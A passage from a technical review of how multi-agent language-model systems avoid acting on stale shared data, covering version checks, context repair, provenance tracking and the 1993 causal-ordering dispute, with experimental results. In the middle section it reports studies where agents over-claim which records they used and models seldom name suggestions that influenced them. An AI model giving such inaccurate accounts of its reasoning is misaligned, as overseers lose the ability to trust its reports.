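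The check has to cover steps that write nothing. A variant that checked only steps that write reduced stale generation in Khan's support-ticket sessions from 33% to 3%. In the remaining cases, an agent read the first version of a ticket and sent its decision to the next agent without writing to the store, while the reporter revised the ticket. The store counted this agent as only a reader, although its message had influenced the next decision.

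None of these rules catches the outdated refund summary. The summarising agent finishes before the policy agent changes the limit, and the policy agent finishes before the approving agent starts, so no steps overlap and nothing changes while the approving agent decides. A single transaction that replaced both the limit and the summary would prevent the error, but somebody would first have to recognise that the two records must be updated together.

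### Khan's levels of protection and their costs

Khan ranks the protections by level. Level 0 prevents none of the errors described earlier, and each higher level protects against one more of them.

| Level | Error it also prevents | Method | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stale generation | Locks, or a check at the end of each step | Live sessions with agents |
| 2 | Causal cascades | Withdraw every step that relied on a withdrawn one | Replays of real sessions, with no errors in 120 |
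| 3 | Tool effects out of order | Release the effects in the intended order | 1,000 artificial runs, with no errors |
| 4 | Phantom tools | Give each step a fixed list of tools and check it at the end | 1,000 artificial runs, with no errors |

The order is partly a matter of choice. Khan notes that 24 orders would be equally valid, so a team whose agents mainly call outside services might add the protection for tool effects first.

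Khan measured the overhead of level 1 by running the editor-reviewer, planner-executor and support-ticket workloads with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The check at the end of each step made no measurable difference to the average price of a session. In a more sensitive comparison of matched GPT-4o sessions, those with level 1 used about 8% more tokens on the planner-executor workload. The software rejected 5% of writes at random in that comparison, so the 8% depends on an assumed conflict rate.

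Locking cost the most on the support-ticket workload, where three agents depend on each other's records. A session with locking cost 1.6 times as much as one without it on GPT-4o, and 2.2 times as much on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan rounds the Claude figure up to a limit of 2.3. The median Claude session took 21.4 seconds with locking and 10.5 without. On the other two workloads, locking added almost nothing.

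A further test with GPT-4o mini deliberately created conflicts, with up to 16 agents using the same record. If *a* is the rate at which the check forces a step to be aborted, then

extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × *a*.

Each abort therefore adds about one repeated generation. The team uses about 11% more tokens at an abort rate of 10%, and about 54% more at 50%. Locking used hardly any extra tokens in this test, but agents spent much longer waiting.

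The overhead measurements from the ordinary workloads need some caution. In Khan's first comparison, both methods discarded the reviewer's write in every editor-reviewer session, and a session's overhead can look low if nobody redoes the discarded work. The steps were also short. An agent that works for ten minutes gives others more time to cause a conflict and loses more work when it has to start again. The software also has to finish the check before it allows any external action, because an abort can't undo one.

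### The 1993 dispute about causal order

Causal order had a prominent early use in Isis, a toolkit for programs that run on several machines. In *Lightweight Causal and Atomic Group Multicast*, Birman, Schiper and Stephenson describe how Isis sends messages to a group in causal order, usually delivering each one as soon as it arrives. In *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, Cheriton and Skeen (1993) argued that the software that carries messages is the wrong place to keep an application's data consistent, because it has no information about what the data means.

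Their first objection concerns hidden channels, which are paths of influence outside the message system. In one example, a process detects a fire and sends a warning. A monitoring program then detects that the fire is out and reports it. A second fire starts, and the first process sends another warning. A third process receives "fire out" last and wrongly concludes that there is no fire. The message system worked correctly, because the events were connected through the fire and not through any message. A shared database can also be a hidden channel if two programs update it in one order and their announcements arrive in the opposite order.

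Another objection is that many application rules are unrelated to causal order. Cheriton and Skeen describe a trading floor where one program announces the price of an option and another calculates a theoretical price from it. The option price changes during the calculation, so a trader's screen shows the new option price next to a theoretical price derived from the old one. The two messages are concurrent, so causal order permits this. Delivering all messages to everyone in the same order would not prevent it either.

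Cheriton and Skeen also objected that message ordering can't treat several updates as a unit, and that it delays messages unnecessarily, a problem they call false causality. If a program happens to receive one message before sending an unrelated one, every program has to receive the first before the second. They preferred to put ordering information in the data. The trading systems they had designed gave each price a version number, and every calculated price had a "dependency" field with the identity and version of the price it was calculated from.

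Their claim that delivering messages in causal order can't even provide causal memory depends on how causal memory is defined. *When is causal broadcast not enough for causal memory* (2024) traces the claim to a 1991 example by Ahamad and colleagues. Suppose two policy agents concurrently write limits of 50 and 70. The agent that wrote 70 then receives the other limit, reads 50 and posts a notice. An approving agent's copy receives 50, then 70, then the notice, so the approving agent reads the notice and a limit of 70. The 1991 definition forbids this because the agent that wrote 70 had already read 50, which established that 50 replaced 70. A later definition, based on a sequence of operations for each agent, allows it because the approving agent's sequence leaves out other agents' reads.

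Birman, who led the work on Isis, argued in *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen's Criticism of Causal and Totally Ordered Communication* that Cheriton and Skeen had treated Isis unfairly and given a distorted and incomplete account of ordering. A reading group at MIT CSAIL (2013) summarises three of his arguments. First, Isis combines causal order with other techniques, such as virtual synchrony, which coordinates messages with changes in the group's membership, so its ordering should not be judged alone. Second, developers should not have to work out the ordering needs of every application when the system can provide a sensible default. Third, Cheriton and Skeen's assumptions about overhead were wrong. The reading group points out that their paper contained no measurements of overhead, and it found the dispute hard to judge without a concrete system to examine.

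### The dispute applied to language-model agents

The trading example has the same structure as the refund summary. The new option price corresponds to "refund limit 50", and the outdated theoretical price corresponds to "refunds up to 100 are allowed". Cheriton and Skeen are right that causal order doesn't help here, but a dependency field would show that the summary is outdated.

Hidden channels are also common in agent teams. Agents read websites, talk to people and run programs that change files, and the software that carries their messages may record none of this. The two agents in the Kubernetes example from Lyu and colleagues affected each other only through the cluster they were both changing. Cheriton and Skeen admit in a footnote that outside channels could in theory defeat version numbers as well. They thought this would rarely happen because computers are much faster than the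 outside world, and they named very long transactions as a possible exception. That exception is ordinary for agents, since a manager can telephone a customer and promise a refund in less time than an agent takes to finish one step.

Their remedy is harder to apply to agents than to trading software. A pricing program has fixed inputs, so its developer knows what belongs in the dependency field. A model's summary may draw on anything in its context window, and Yu and colleagues observe that dependencies between agents are implicit rather than declared. This strengthens Birman's case for a default. If the summarising agent read the limit through a recorded channel, causal order includes that dependency even if nobody declared it.

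The default creates false causality, because an agent that has searched an entire code repository appears to depend on all of it. If the only consequence is that a message waits a few milliseconds, the agent loses almost nothing, so the objection about delay is weaker than it was in 1993. The objection is stronger if a message goes missing, because everything that appears to depend on that message has to wait too. If the software makes an agent repeat its work for each apparent dependency, the agent has to generate its output again for every false one.

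## Tracking what each agent has read and still holds in its context

An agent's context can be out of date even when the shared store is consistent, because the text from an earlier read stays in the prompt after the record changes. Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent treats a value it has read as a fixed premise unless the software triggers another read or sends a message about the change.

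*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) borrows a method from processor caches. A coordinator tracks which agents have a copy of each document. When one agent changes the document, the coordinator marks the other copies invalid, and the agents holding them must fetch the new version before using the document again. Sending an 8,192-token plan to five agents at each of 50 steps would instead take about two million tokens, most of them unchanged. In Parakhin's simulations, invalidation used 95% fewer tokens than resending everything when documents rarely changed, and 84% fewer when they changed often.

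The simulations covered only the traffic between the agents and the store. A processor can't use a cache entry marked invalid, but a model processes everything in its context window, including an old copy that a coordinator has marked invalid elsewhere.

### Two records of an agent's reads

To detect stale information, the software needs a delivery log of the versions it has given each agent and a context inventory of the copies still in each agent's prompt. Let latest(*k*) be the version of record *k* that an agent received most recently, and current(*k*) the version now in the store. The software can detect a stale read from the log by checking whether latest(*k*) ≠ current(*k*), and a stale copy from the inventory by checking whether the agent's context contains any version of *k* other than current(*k*).

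The two can disagree. Suppose the refund limit has changed from version 1 (100) to version 2 (50):

| What the approving agent has done | Latest version in the log | Copies in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Read the limit before the change | 1 | Version 1 |
| Read it before the change and again afterwards | 2 | Versions 1 and 2 |
| Read it before the change, then lost the text through compaction | 1 | None |
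| Received a message from a colleague quoting the old limit | None | "100", with no version |

In the second row, the agent is up to date according to the log, but its prompt contains both limits. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls it "state drift" when an agent has the relevant fact in its context but acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. Better retrieval doesn't fix this, because the agent already has the information.

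In the third row, the agent has no old copy to repair, but it may have decided that 80 is acceptable before compaction removed the limit. Only the log shows that this decision could be based on version 1. The message in the fourth row is a hidden channel, and neither record connects it to the limit.

The software has to keep these records while the agent runs. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains that an agent's reads and writes come together in its context window, which nobody can recreate from the original inputs because it includes earlier model output.

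### S-Bus and its server-side log

Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, describes a server that keeps the delivery log automatically. Agents read and write shared records through it using HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. They don't have to declare what they have read, because the server reconstructs each agent's read set from its requests:

1. When an agent reads a record, the server adds the record's name and version to that agent's log.
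2. The model generates its output, and the agent asks the server to save it. This request is called a commit.
3. The server briefly blocks other writes and compares the versions in the log with the current ones.
4. If another record that the agent read has changed, the server rejects the commit. It also does so if someone has changed the record that the agent wants to replace.
5. A rejected agent reads the records again, generates new output and retries.

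In Khan's example, several coding agents read a shared database schema, which specifies PostgreSQL. One agent then switches the schema to SQLite. Two others have already read the old version and are writing a migration script and tests for PostgreSQL. S-Bus rejects both commits because the schema has changed since the agents read it. HTTP's conditional writes would allow both, because they check only whether the file being replaced has changed, and nobody else has touched the script or the tests.

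The version numbers should come from the software, not the model. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared the two sources on identical requests by small open models. With the number the model wrote in its request, the check allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, but with the number the software recorded at the time of the read, it allowed none. In 43.7% of its requests, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different version from the one it had seen. A wrong number is dangerous when it happens to match the record's new version, because the check then passes.

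### 590 outdated commits

To test S-Bus, Khan had four agents design a data pipeline. Each agent wrote the record for one component, such as storage or monitoring, and read all four records. With the check switched off, 590 of 639 commits (92%) came from an agent whose log contained an outdated version of another agent's record. With the check on, none of the 638 accepted commits did.

The zero shows that the software follows its rule of rejecting exactly these commits. The 92% depends heavily on the design of the test, in which all four agents kept changing records that the others had read. The check also caused a lot of repeated work, since the server rejected about 15 commits per run and accepted 16.

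Khan did not measure whether the 590 outdated commits made the pipelines worse. In a separate test of 600 runs, where each agent again had its own record, a language model judged every result coherent, with or without the check. This suggests that many version changes have little effect on the work, at least when the agents' tasks are fairly independent. Zheng and colleagues found that a version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a concurrent change, though that share depends on the mix of changes they chose.

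Unnecessary rejections can waste more tokens and time than running agents concurrently saves. On the ten pairs of conflicting tasks that Lyu and colleagues built, rejecting and restarting agents used 1.83 times as many tokens as running the two agents one after the other, and took slightly longer.

S-Bus also compares versions only when an agent commits, so it can't stop the approving agent from paying the 80 through an outside service before writing anything to the store.

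### The gap between logged reads and actual use

An agent often relies on a record long after reading it. In a test on software tasks, Khan counted the reads that the server logged in each step and the records that the agent named in its output but had not read in that step. Logged reads made up only 26.1% of the total, ranging from 16.4% to 48.9% across ten kinds of task.

S-Bus can detect a stale record even when an agent reuses it without reading it again, so it does not necessarily miss three quarters of stale reads. Suppose the approving agent reads the limit in step 5 and uses it again in step 12 from its conversation history. The server records no read in step 12, but it can still compare the log entry from step 5 with the current version. Over whole sessions, the log contained 99.8% of the records that agents reported using.

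However, those reports aren't reliable. Khan took 400 step-record pairs from a related experiment and checked whether the agent's output at each step had needed the record. A language-model judge rejected 32% of the agents' claims to have used a record, and a human annotator rejected 49%.

Khan concludes from this that the log covers less than 70% of genuine reads, but over-claiming alone doesn't imply that. If the log contains 99.8% of claimed uses and about half the claims are genuine, it must contain at least 99.6% of the genuine ones. The larger uncertainty is about records that influenced an agent but don't appear in its report, which the 99.8% figure excludes.

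Models often fail to mention what influenced them. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked eleven leading models questions that came with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. Each model had to end its answer by stating what it had relied on. When the suggestion was influential, nine of the eleven models named it only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

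The questions tested general knowledge, so the rates may differ for agents reading shared records. Even so, the rates are a good reason not to let agents fill in their own read logs. Removing a record and regenerating the output gives better evidence of that record's influence, but doing this for each of 50 records would take far too much computation for routine checks.

### Log entries that do not match the prompt

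Even a complete log of requests can misrepresent what an agent was working from. In one of Khan's tests, an agent stopped reading the shared record after the fifth step and worked from a snapshot taken at the start, but it put the current version number on its commits. The server accepted the commits because the log had no entry linking the agent's later work to the snapshot.

The outdated snapshot seemed to help. A language-model judge found errors in 29% of the results with the snapshot and 41% without it. Khan's explanation is that agents reading the same current text kept proposing the same fix, while the agent with the old text worked on something else.

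Another test had the opposite problem, in that the log was current but the output came from old text. When an agent's output mentioned a shared record, software fetched the latest version and updated the log, but did not have the model regenerate the output. The results were as corrupted as they had been with no check. The software should therefore log a new version only for output that the model generates after receiving it.

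### Several agents writing one text

Khan designed S-Bus for teams in which each agent writes its own record. It can make the results worse when all the agents write to the same record. In 180 runs, four agents edited a single shared text, such as an investment plan or a patient's record. A language model judged the final text contradictory in all 90 runs with the check and in 77 of the 90 (85.6%) without it.

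Without the check, the agents overwrote each other, and only a quarter of their contributions survived. With it, agents retried rejected contributions, and 53% made it into the text. But the text then contained incompatible instructions, such as one to put 65% of a portfolio into equities and another to put in 60%.

Nobody had compared the judge's ratings with human ones, and most of the texts were contradictory even without the check. The difference between 85.6% and 100% therefore matters less than both methods' failure to produce usable texts. An agent can read the latest version and still disagree with it. Khan recommends that agents take turns when they have to write a text together.

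### How Concord repairs the context

Liu and colleagues built Concord to deal with the stale copies that S-Bus leaves in the prompt. When a tool result enters an agent's context, Concord records the result's source and version, the lines the agent read, and the result's position in the context. It also indexes all copies by source, including copies held by other agents.

In the tested version, Concord detects changes through the tool that agents use to edit files. After an edit, Concord computes a fingerprint of the file's contents. If the fingerprint has changed, it finds the affected copies, ignoring edits to lines that an agent never read.

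It can then replace the old text, mark it as stale, leave it out of future prompts or make the agent read the source again. The tested version chose according to the size of the edit. It replaced a passage if the length was unchanged and at most a fifth of the tokens differed (or at most two tokens, in short passages). It also replaced a passage if the old and new versions were otherwise very similar. After a larger edit, it left out the old passage and made the agent read the file again.

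Changing "refund limit 100" to "refund limit 50" counts as a small edit, so the approving agent would find 50 in its context the next time the software called the model. S-Bus would let the agent finish its work and then reject the commit.

### Alerts, diffs and repairs compared

Liu and colleagues compared Concord with simpler methods on the 40 tasks described earlier, in which an agent reads a false fact and the software then restores the original. One method added an alert to the next tool result, naming the changed file. Another gave the agent a diff tool, which showed the old and new text side by side, and blocked the agent's answer until it had looked at the latest changes.

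| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Diff tool | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

*Correct answers out of 40*

The diff tool was the most expensive method because agents kept having to call it. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens.

The GLM 5.2 runs suggest that alerts often failed because the agent didn't reread the file. The alert named the file without giving its new contents, and the agent didn't reread it in 22 of 40 cases. It answered correctly in only 6 of those 22, compared with 17 of the 18 cases where it did reread. The agent chose whether to reread, so part of this difference may come from the tasks.

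Agents may skip such checks to save effort. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes a test by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited a constraint that no longer applied. The agents rarely checked the source record when they had a budget of two verification actions, but did so in 88.7% of cases when they had four.

More informative notices work better. Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent system tells an agent which object changed and its new value, then lets the agent decide whether its plan is affected. The agents misjudged this in 5 of 100 trials. In the Kubernetes case, after learning that the other agent had replaced the faulty image, the canary agent changed only that setting. It did so 6.4 seconds after the replacement, whereas restarting its whole task took about 29 seconds.

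Zheng and colleagues tested the wording directly. After their software had blocked an unsafe action, they gave the agent one of four notices and recorded how often it tried the action again:

| Notice | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
| A required condition has failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
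| Which condition failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

The approving agent should therefore do better with "the limit is now 50, so a refund of 80 is too high" than with "the refund policy has changed". To write the longer notice, the software needs to know which condition the pending action depends on. Where the notice appears may matter too, since *Experience Rot* found that agents used documentation much more when it was attached to the task message than when it was in the system prompt or a tool's description.

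Even with the diff tool, which showed agents the old and new text, each model gave between two and nine wrong answers. The old passage was still in the context, and agents sometimes followed it. Concord avoids this by replacing or removing the passage, but only if it has registered the passage as a tool result. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes another source of old text, the instruction file that coding agents receive at the start of a session. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" may only describe how the code looked when someone wrote the line. Claude Code introduces the file by saying that the file's instructions override default behaviour, whereas the current code arrives as an ordinary tool result.

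### Limits of the Concord test

Forty correct answers out of 40 are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. Ordinary work may also differ considerably from these tasks. Liu and colleagues used only local files and a single agent with four tools, and every change went through the editing tool that Concord monitored. If another agent had changed a file with a shell command, the prototype would not have detected it.

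The questions also came from a public dataset, and the restored text always contained the original answer, so a model might have known some of the answers from its training. Training wouldn't help it with a shop's new refund limit. Prior knowledge could have raised the scores in every condition, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between them.

Repairing a context takes more computation than token counts show. Model providers save computation when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, and Lyu and colleagues note that agent software adds new text only at the end partly for this reason. If Concord corrects a passage near the beginning, the provider has to reprocess everything after it. The edited context also no longer shows what the agent had read when it made its earlier decisions, so anyone investigating a wrong refund will need the delivery log as well.

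Concord does not correct summaries, plans or decisions that the agent has already based on the old text. If the approving agent has written "80 is within the limit, so approve it", Concord changes the limit to 50 but leaves that sentence unchanged. The agent's context then contains both the current limit and an outdated conclusion. To find the outdated conclusion, the software would need a record of which inputs the agent based it on.

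## Provenance: tracing plans and summaries back to their inputs

Provenance is a history of where an item came from, including the records an agent used to reach a conclusion such as "80 is within the limit". Software can use provenance to trace forward from a changed record to whatever depends on it, or back from an intended action to the records it was based on.

### Entities, activities and agents

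The standard vocabulary comes from the World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013), which has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity and may be a person, an organisation or a program.

An entity has fixed aspects, so each version of the refund limit is a separate entity. Version 2 (50) is a revision of version 1 (100).

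| PROV term | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Activity | The step in which the summarising agent writes "refunds up to 100 are allowed" |
| Agent | The summarising agent |
| Usage | The step reads version 1 of the limit |
| Generation | The step produces the summary |
| Derivation | The summary comes from version 1 of the limit |

A derivation graph has an arrow from each derived entity to its sources. If the approving agent uses the summary to approve a refund of 80, the path runs from the approval to the summary, then to version 1 of the limit.

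Under W3C's provenance standard, an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second being derived from the first. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. The standard doesn't specify how to determine whether a derivation exists. This is a serious gap for language models, because software can log every text in the context window, but the log doesn't show which ones shaped the output.

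*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the W3C PROV standard to workflows that include AI agents. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends logging, for each memory an agent retrieves, its original source, whether it is still valid, and which claims, tool calls and later memories it led to. If a memory turns out to be wrong, software can use these records to withdraw only what depends on it.

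### Truth maintenance

Programs stored the reasons for their conclusions long before a web standard for provenance existed. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system stored one or more justifications with each belief. A belief was "in" as long as at least one justification held, and "out" otherwise. When a premise failed, the system relabelled the beliefs that had lost their support.

Suppose the belief "this refund of 80 is allowed" is justified by the refund limit of 100. When the limit falls to 50, the belief is no longer justified. If a manager had also approved this particular refund, the belief would remain justified by that approval.

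Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to memories written in ordinary language. When new evidence replaces a memory, their software marks the old memory as superseded. It then flags claims based on that memory for verification, and labels decisions that relied on those claims historical only. All the texts stay in the store, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. On 300 test questions, switching off this propagation raised wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

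The researchers themselves also supplied the links between memories. In Doyle's system, the links came from a reasoning program that kept a list of the premises it had just applied. A language model keeps no such list, so agent systems have to get the links some other way.

### What a plan used, what the agent holds and what the owner has

PlanFence, the system that Chen and colleagues built for inherited plans, gets the links between stored text and its inputs from application code. Each shared item, such as the refund limit, has one owner, and only that agent may change it. Every version of an item has its own ID and never changes. When an agent stores a plan or summary, the application attaches the IDs of the records it gave the model.

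The application also lists the items on which each protected action depends. (A protected action is an external action that must pass the check before it goes ahead.) For each listed item *x*, PlanFence compares three versions:

- *F*(*x*), the version behind the plan
- *C*(*x*), the latest version that the acting agent holds
- *H*(*x*), the version that the owner has now

An action has observation currency if *C*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every listed item, and derivation currency if *F*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) for every listed item. Either can hold without the other:

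| Situation | *F* | *C* | *H* | Current in which sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval rests on the old limit, and the approving agent has since read the new one | 1 | 2 | 2 | Observation only |
| A colleague based the approval on the new limit, but the approving agent's own copy is old | 2 | 1 | 2 | Derivation only |
| The approval rests on the new limit, and the approving agent holds it | 2 | 2 | 2 | Both |

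Rereading the limit can't fix the approval in the top row, because it changes *C* but not *F*. PlanFence releases an action only if all three versions agree, so it also rejects the approval in the middle row, even though that approval is based on the right limit.

### Recovering the inputs of an inherited plan

The acting agent may never have seen what the plan's author read. PlanFence recovers it from the stored links:

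1. It starts from the records that supplied the details of the action.
2. If a record is not a version of a listed item, it follows the record's links to its sources.
3. When it reaches a version of a listed item, it notes the version and goes no further along that branch.
4. It finishes all the other branches, since one of them may lead to a different version of the same item.
5. If a listed item turns up in no version, or in more than one, it blocks the action.

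The versions the trace has recorded form the dependency frontier. The trace must stop at a listed item because version 2 of the limit may link back to version 1 as its predecessor. If it continued, a plan based only on version 2 would appear to rest on both.

For the refund of 80, the links lead from the approval to the summary and then to version 1 of the limit. The policy agent reports that it now has version 2, so PlanFence requests a replacement plan. In the experiments, the model received the old action and the new requirement, but not its earlier conversation. The software stores the new decision with a link to version 2 and checks it again. If the limit has changed again, PlanFence blocks the action because it allows only one replacement.

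The original refund example would end differently because the approving agent has both the new limit and the old summary in its context when it decides. If the application links the decision to both texts, one branch leads to version 2 of the limit and the other to version 1. PlanFence then blocks the refund under the fifth rule without requesting a new plan, so someone would have to replace the summary before the agent could decide.

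Allowing one replacement also lets frequent changes stop all work. In a replay with a two-second replanning delay and two changes per second to the relevant item, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. When only an unrelated item changed at that rate, it allowed all 30. An agent that reserves stock might face such frequent changes, though few shops change their refund limit that often.

### From 0 of 30 to 30 of 30

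S-Bus, the server that logs each agent's reads, can compare versions correctly but may lack the versions that matter after a handoff. Chen and colleagues showed this by replaying 30 recorded decisions in which the requirement changed after planning. They kept S-Bus's version check unchanged and varied only the information it received.

| Information given to the check | Conflicts detected |
|---|---|
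| The log of an agent that planned and acted itself | 30 of 30 |
| The log of an agent that inherited the plan | 0 of 30 |
| The same log, plus the versions behind the plan | 30 of 30 |

The inheriting agent had read only the new requirement, so its log contained nothing out of date. PlanFence recovered the versions from the plan's links and detected 29 of the 30 conflicts. The remaining trial timed out during start-up.

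The researchers also ran 30 live workflows, each with five agents based on the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The agents handled reservations, orders and software deployments, and the researchers changed one requirement after planning. The agents completed all 30 tasks with PlanFence and all 30 with a central service that stored the same kind of links, so the benefit comes from having the links, regardless of where they are stored.

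A method that only refreshed the agent's memory completed none of the tasks, largely because it was designed to fetch the new requirement after the executing agent had generated its action. In a fairer version, the executing agent received the new requirement beforehand and chose the right action in 28 of 30 tasks, but the team still completed none of them. An auditing agent, working from the old requirement, followed each correct action with a wrong one. PlanFence avoided this by also passing the checked inputs to the auditing agent.

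An earlier set of 30 workflows, run without an inserted change or any check, suggests that the problem can also arise on its own. In 15 of them, the executing agent held the revised requirement but followed a plan based on the original one and took the wrong action. In another 10, the plan was also outdated, but the agent acted correctly. The researchers defined this measure only after seeing the runs.

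### The assumptions behind PlanFence's guarantee

Chen and colleagues proved that reading newer versions never changes a plan's frontier. They also proved that if *F* = *H* for every listed item, then every input the list covers matches the version its owner returned during the check. The proof assumes that:

- each ID permanently identifies one record's content, its item and its links
- the links correctly name the shared inputs recorded for each plan or summary
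- the list includes every shared input that matters to the action
- for each of these inputs, a path of links leads from the plan to the version behind it without first passing through another listed item
- the chain of records is finite, and every record the check needs stays available until it finishes
- owners are honest
- the software authenticates the owners' replies and verifies each record's identity and integrity

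The system also gives each item a single owner and makes no provision for ownership to change.

Even when all this holds, the guarantee covers each input only up to its owner's reply. Two owners may reply at different moments, so their versions may never have been current at the same time. An input can also change between the reply and the payment. This happened once in the replays with continuing updates, about nine milliseconds after the owner's reply arrived. Preventing it would require the check and the payment to happen as one step. The check also takes time because it needs a reply from every relevant owner.

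### From draft to action-safe

PlanFence does nothing about a stale summary until an agent tries to act on it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controls what enters shared memory and, when a record is withdrawn, repairs whatever depends on it.

A record in MemTX starts out raw and can become tentative, validated, committed and finally action-safe. Three other states are for records that fail a check (quarantined), lose to a newer value (superseded) or have to go for good (revoked). An agent writes its drafts inside a transaction, which begins with a snapshot of the store. Before a draft becomes a committed record, it has to pass four checks:

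1. Evidence: the writer's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source has an authority score of at least 0.9.
2. Validity: the period to which the record applies includes the present.
3. Conflict: if a rival value entered the store after the snapshot, the late draft fails, however authoritative its source. Otherwise the more authoritative source wins, and a tie between different sources goes to the user.
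4. Dependencies: none of the records behind the draft is awaiting revocation.

The conflict check also rejects drafts based on a revoked record, and drafts that would move private content into a wider scope.

MemTX blocks irreversible calls, such as paying a refund, while tentative records exist outside the transaction's snapshot. These records include the agent's own drafts, so an approving agent has to commit its decision before it pays. For transactions the developer has labelled as external actions, the snapshot must also contain at least one action-safe record. That record can be about anything, so an action-safe note of the shop's opening hours would meet the condition for a refund.

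### Repairing what depends on a withdrawn record

When someone revokes a committed record or a transaction fails, MemTX follows the links forward and treats each dependent according to its type:

| Dependent | Response |
|---|---|
| Belief | Revoke it |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantine it until someone rebuilds it from the remaining sources |
| Reversible tool action | Log that someone needs to reverse it |
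| Irreversible tool action | Log it as a leaked effect |

In the shop, revoking the limit of 100 would quarantine the summary. If the agent had already paid the refund of 80, the revocation would also flag that refund, but the log entries would not recover the money. Replacing the limit with a newer value does not start a repair, so the policy agent would have to revoke the old limit explicitly.

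Li and colleagues tested MemTX and eight other methods on 90 tasks. In 60 of these, a corrupted or outdated record could lead to an error. The other 30 were legitimate tasks that a system would fail if it blocked everything. MemTX did best with four of the five models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini), completing between 81% and 96% of the tasks. With GPT-5.5 it completed 76%, effectively tying with the best alternative at 78%. In a separate set of 24 refund cases, MemTX led to no irreversible actions based on a wrong value with any model, while each of the other methods led to such actions in at least an eighth of the cases. The researchers designed the tasks around the failures that MemTX addresses, so its advantage may be smaller on ordinary work.

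Removing the cascading repair lowered the success rate by about eleven percentage points. Treating all dependents alike did not change the rate, so sorting them by type only improves the records for a later investigation. The main tests did not use the stricter condition for external actions. When the researchers later applied it to every transaction on a harder set of 56 tasks, the system completed 13 to 17 fewer tasks if the store began without action-safe records, and at most two fewer if its records had already matured.

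A program also enumerated 5,530,160 possible states of the protocol and found no violation of the rules for blocking calls and repairing dependents. The search covered at most four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps, with two of the four risk levels and two of the six record types, so it can't rule out an error that needs a fifth record. The verification did expose a fault in which an aborted transaction left some dependents unrepaired.

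### Checking forwards and backwards

Suppose the shop has based a summary, a reply template and 40 pending decisions on the old limit, and has already paid one refund. A forward search from the revoked limit finds all of these at once, including the payment. However, the search needs a service that tracks every link in the store, and it processes pending decisions that may never be carried out.

PlanFence's backward search examines only the decision an agent is about to carry out. Each decision carries its own links, so agents with separate memory stores can use the search without a central index. But the search leaves the summary and the template in place for other agents to read, and it doesn't look for payments already made. A shop could use forward repair to clean up the memory store and a backward check just before each payment.

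### Keeping what an update overwrites

Both searches need old records. PlanFence has to open version 1 of the limit to recognise it as a limit. If the store has deleted that version, the check blocks every plan that traces back to it.

*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) keeps the losing fact whenever two stored facts contradict each other. The winning fact goes into a current row, which agents read by default, and the losing fact goes into an audit row. Each fact has two periods, one for when it holds in the world and one for when the store treated it as current. In Wang's example, a patient's record lists her medication as penicillin from March, and another writer changes it to amoxicillin in April. A later reader can look up what she was taking on a given day, or what the store contained on that day.

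This lets the shop distinguish between the limit that applies to a claim from last month and the limit the approving agent found at ten yesterday. In Wang's tests, overwritten facts could always be recovered with audit rows and never without them, as expected from the design.

TOKI also saves the verdict when a language model decides which fact wins. If the model chooses one of the two facts with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is one half. An investigator who asked the model again might therefore get a different winner, so it is safer to read the saved verdict. But the audit rows don't identify what other agents derived from the losing fact, so an investigator can use them to recover the old refund limit but not to find the outdated summary.

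### Missing links

None of these systems can check an input that nobody declared. In PlanFence's unstaged workflows, the plans mentioned the requirement in their text but did not link to its record, so a version check had nothing to follow. MemTX had the same problem in a group of harder tasks where an agent copied private content into a shared summary without naming the source. All nine methods failed every task in this group with every model.

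Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured how much missing links matter. In their simulated chats, an agent checks that a software library passes verification and remembers the result. Much later, the user mentions that someone has revoked a signing key the library depends on, but doesn't mention the library. When their system, Tether, stores a result, it has a language model record what the result depends on. When an agent later reads the result, Tether presents it as unsettled if any of those dependencies has failed or has a newer version.

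The agent published 62% of the items affected by an upstream failure when it used an ordinary memory of separate facts, compared with 0.3% when it used Tether. Treating every stored result as unsettled after any failure was equally safe and needed no links, but it required 32% more verification calls than Tether.

Those results depend on the user stating the dependencies in the same session as the verification. When the user stated them in a later session, Tether captured only 66% of the links, and the agent published 22% of the affected items. Across all timings in that test, the agent published 1 of the 370 affected items that had a complete chain of links and 40 of the 81 that had a missing link. The researchers advise verifying everything when links may be incomplete and even one such mistake would be unacceptable.

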